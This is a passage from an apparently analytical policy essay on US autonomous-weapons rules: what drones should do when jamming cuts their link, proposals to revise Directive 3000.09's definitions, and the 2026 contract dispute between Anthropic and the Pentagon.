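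A treaty could also be as vague as the directive. Tan regards "meaningful human control" as no clearer than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and lawyers could argue for years about whether a commander who sets a 40-minute limit has meaningful control. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much easier to apply, though many of the tanks and trucks that count as equipment have people inside. The United States could pass such a ban without waiting for other countries, and Human Rights Watch recommends national law as well as a treaty. None of the bills described earlier clearly contains such a ban.

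### Why militaries don't want weapons to stop when jammed

The best argument for latitude is that if every weapon had to stop when it lost contact with its operator, an enemy could disarm a force by jamming its communications.

In the war in Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS researchers Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande call dependence on a continuous link the "one critical weakness" of today's unmanned systems. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of these drones crash or drift off course.

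Bondar and Mande's account supports the claim that jamming is a serious problem, but not any particular figure for how much autonomy would help. They don't estimate how many drones each side loses to jamming, or how much more often a drone hits its target when it can guide itself at the end of its flight.

Both sides have responded by putting more software on board. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb drones and Russia's V2U, both described earlier, could reportedly do more when out of contact with their operators.

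It is unclear whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement is more cautious and fits better with their description of a typical strike, in which three to six people are needed to get one small drone to its target. If that statement is right, drones came to dominate the war while people were still choosing nearly all the targets.

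The size of those crews gives militaries another reason to want autonomy besides jamming. Software that chose targets would let one person manage many drones, even with a perfect link. A military could therefore cite jamming to justify a weapon it wants mainly to save labour. Reviewers should ask whether a programme is meant to overcome jamming or to save labour, since only jamming prevents a person from approving each target.

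### Does jamming justify choosing new targets?

A drone can resist jamming by finishing an attack on a target its pilot has chosen, or by finding a new target for itself. The evidence from Ukraine is much stronger for the first ability.

How much each ability helps depends on when the jamming starts. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a unit sends 100 piloted drones to attack vehicles.

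| | Jamming near the target | Jamming on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Lose the link before the pilot picks a target | 20 | 60 |
| Lose the link afterwards | 50 | 30 |
| Keep the link | 30 | 10 |
| **Drones that can attack if they must always stop** | 30 | 10 |
| **If they may finish selected targets** | 80 | 40 |
| **If they may also choose new targets** | 100 | 100 |

Letting drones finish attacks on selected targets restores 50 of the 70 attacks that jamming would have prevented when the jammer protects only the area around the vehicles, but only 30 of 90 when the jammer reaches further out. An enemy who knew that American drones could finish their attacks would have good reason to jam them earlier, so the benefit might shrink over time.

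The other 60 drones would attack targets that no person had looked at. If their software misidentified one target in 20, they would hit about three wrong vehicles, and nobody could call them off.

Operators can resist early jamming without letting the drone select its own target. They can select a fixed target, such as a bridge or a known radar site, before launch. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, by CSIS's count, and the basic model flies to coordinates that its crew has entered. A jammer's transmissions reveal its position, so an operator may be able to select it as a target too. Radio jamming can't cut the link to a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits how far the drone can fly.

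Human selection of a target doesn't make an attack lawful. Russia has used Shahed drones in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities, and people chose where to send them. A rule that a person must select each target protects civilians from software errors, but not from a commander who is careless or wants to hit them.

This leaves a narrower case for letting a weapon choose new targets after it loses contact. It applies when the target moves or hasn't been found yet, and the link is likely to fail before an operator can look at the target. Examples include a mobile missile launcher behind enemy lines and warships in a distant part of the Pacific. A military that could never attack such important targets under jamming would be at a real disadvantage. But the argument doesn't extend to every drone that might be jammed.

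The directive also applies the same general standard to a missile over the sea and a robot in a city, and leaves reviewers and commanders to account for the difference. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Horowitz similarly expects them to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner". A critic and a defender of these weapons thus make nearly the same distinction, and the directive could adopt it.

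### Three possible rules

A rule on lost contact could require a weapon to stop every time, let it finish attacks on targets already selected, or let it keep choosing targets within its limits. The two versions of the directive treat these options as follows.

| What the weapon does without a link | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | Permits this but doesn't require it | Permits this but doesn't require it |
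| Finishes only selected targets | Requires this limit for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, perhaps only as a condition for skipping senior review | Permits this without senior review, but has no separate rule requiring the limit |
| Chooses new targets within its limits | Leaves this to senior review, unless exempt | Leaves this to senior review, unless exempt |

A rule that weapons must always stop when they lose contact would be the easiest to understand and test, but also the most useful to an enemy, who could trigger it by jamming the link. Many homing missiles have no link after launch, so a literal version of the rule would also ban weapons that militaries have used for decades. If DoD made an exception for missiles, it would have to explain why a drone with a similar seeker deserves stricter treatment.

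Allowing a weapon that loses contact to attack targets an operator has already selected avoids most of these problems. A person has judged each target, and the enemy can no longer save one by jamming the link in the last kilometre. But the judgment can go out of date, as when tanks scatter or a truck drives into a village, so the rule works best with a short time limit between selection and impact.

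For some weapons, this option has the same effect as stopping. The radar-hunting munition loses its link at minute 12, before it reaches its box. Its operator has selected only a type of radar, not a particular one, so the munition would have nothing it could attack. A military that wants to use it under jamming needs permission to let it choose its own target.

If a weapon may continue within its limits after losing contact, an enemy gains little by jamming the operator's link. Civilians' safety then depends on how well the commander set the limits and how reliably the software recognises its targets. Letting the weapon continue may be quite safe at sea, with a 40-minute limit and a warship as the target, but it probably isn't in a town. The 2023 text would allow either if the reviewers agreed.

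By default, weapons that lose contact should probably be allowed to attack only targets an operator has already selected. Officials could still approve a weapon that chooses new targets, but they would have to specify the types of target, the surroundings and the longest permitted time without contact. They could also limit the targets to objects that are military by nature, as the Red Cross proposes. This would keep most of the military benefit demonstrated in the war in Ukraine, and anyone seeking more latitude for a weapon would have to show why already selected targets were not enough. The senior review could already work this way in practice, but the directive doesn't require it to.

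### Proposals to change the definitions

The update that the President ordered in June 2026 prompted several proposals for better definitions. Tan, writing for the legal site Just Security in July, thinks the directive needs only modest changes. Tan wants the Pentagon to explain how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and to address difficult cases such as the scattered tanks.

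Guidance on what counts as a selected target would be particularly useful for weapons out of contact. If drones may attack only targets that an operator has already selected, somebody has to decide when a group of tanks is no longer the one the operator selected. The Pentagon could say that drones may attack a tank from the original formation only if they, or another sensor, have tracked it continuously since its selection. Without that tracking, drones that arrived 20 minutes later and found three tanks in a wood would have to leave them alone, unless senior officials had approved the drones as autonomous weapons.

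Tan also wants the update to cover AI agents that plan operations and recommend actions to commanders. Bondar and Mande would go further. They define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons.

Suppose command software assigns a truck to a drone, jamming cuts the drone's link, and the drone finishes the attack. No person selected the truck, although the drone by itself seems semi-autonomous because it attacked only the target it was given. The 2023 text requires an operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's target, so a careful reader would already treat the drone and the software together as autonomous. The CSIS definition would make this explicit, and would stop a programme from dividing one autonomous weapon into two parts that don't look autonomous separately.

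Neither proposal specifies how much attention a person must give each target. If the software lists 50 targets and an operator approves them all in five minutes, each gets an average of six seconds. The operator has still formally selected every target, so the drones could attack them all after losing contact. A minimum standard for selection, such as requiring the operator to look at a current image of each target, would protect civilians better in this case than a new definition.

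Bondar and Mande also want the military to start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises, and to evaluate systematically how the software behaves and where it fails. They argue that waiting has drawbacks, because Russia learns from every engagement. Exercises are a good place to learn what weapons do under jamming, since mistakes there need not kill anyone. However, neither their proposals nor Tan's include a rule on what a weapon should do when its link fails.

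### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to leave the use of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's judgment. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, as had Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon later asked these companies to allow every lawful use of their models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to relax its terms but would not allow its models' use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

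Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* noted that OpenAI soon signed a deal that allowed "any lawful use".

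The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review that decision.

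The appeals court's majority accepted an argument much like the one about jamming. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. For a commander, a supplier's restriction and an enemy's jammer could both stop a weapon when it is most needed. But the Pentagon can read a supplier's terms before it buys, and can choose another supplier.

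Directive 3000.09 already required testing and legal review for all fully autonomous weapons, and senior review for most of them. If Anthropic had trusted that process to keep unreliable AI out of weapons, it could have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Instead it wanted its own prohibition in the contract. One good reason for this is that the directive is policy, not law. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" agrees in advance to whatever a later version permits, and the President ordered a new version just over three months after the break with Anthropic.

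Human Rights Watch took the dispute as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It added that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That claim seems overstated, because the requirement is in the directive and the Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy in April. The Arms Control Association wrote more cautiously that the January order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

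The dispute is only modest evidence about the directive. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about possible future uses. Amodei said he objected because the technology was not reliable enough, and the other point of disagreement, surveillance, has nothing to do with the directive. OpenAI may have accepted the same terms because it trusted the Pentagon more or because it wanted the contract. But Anthropic knew its models' weaknesses well and had a great deal of money at stake, and it still did not consider the Pentagon's internal review a sufficient safeguard.
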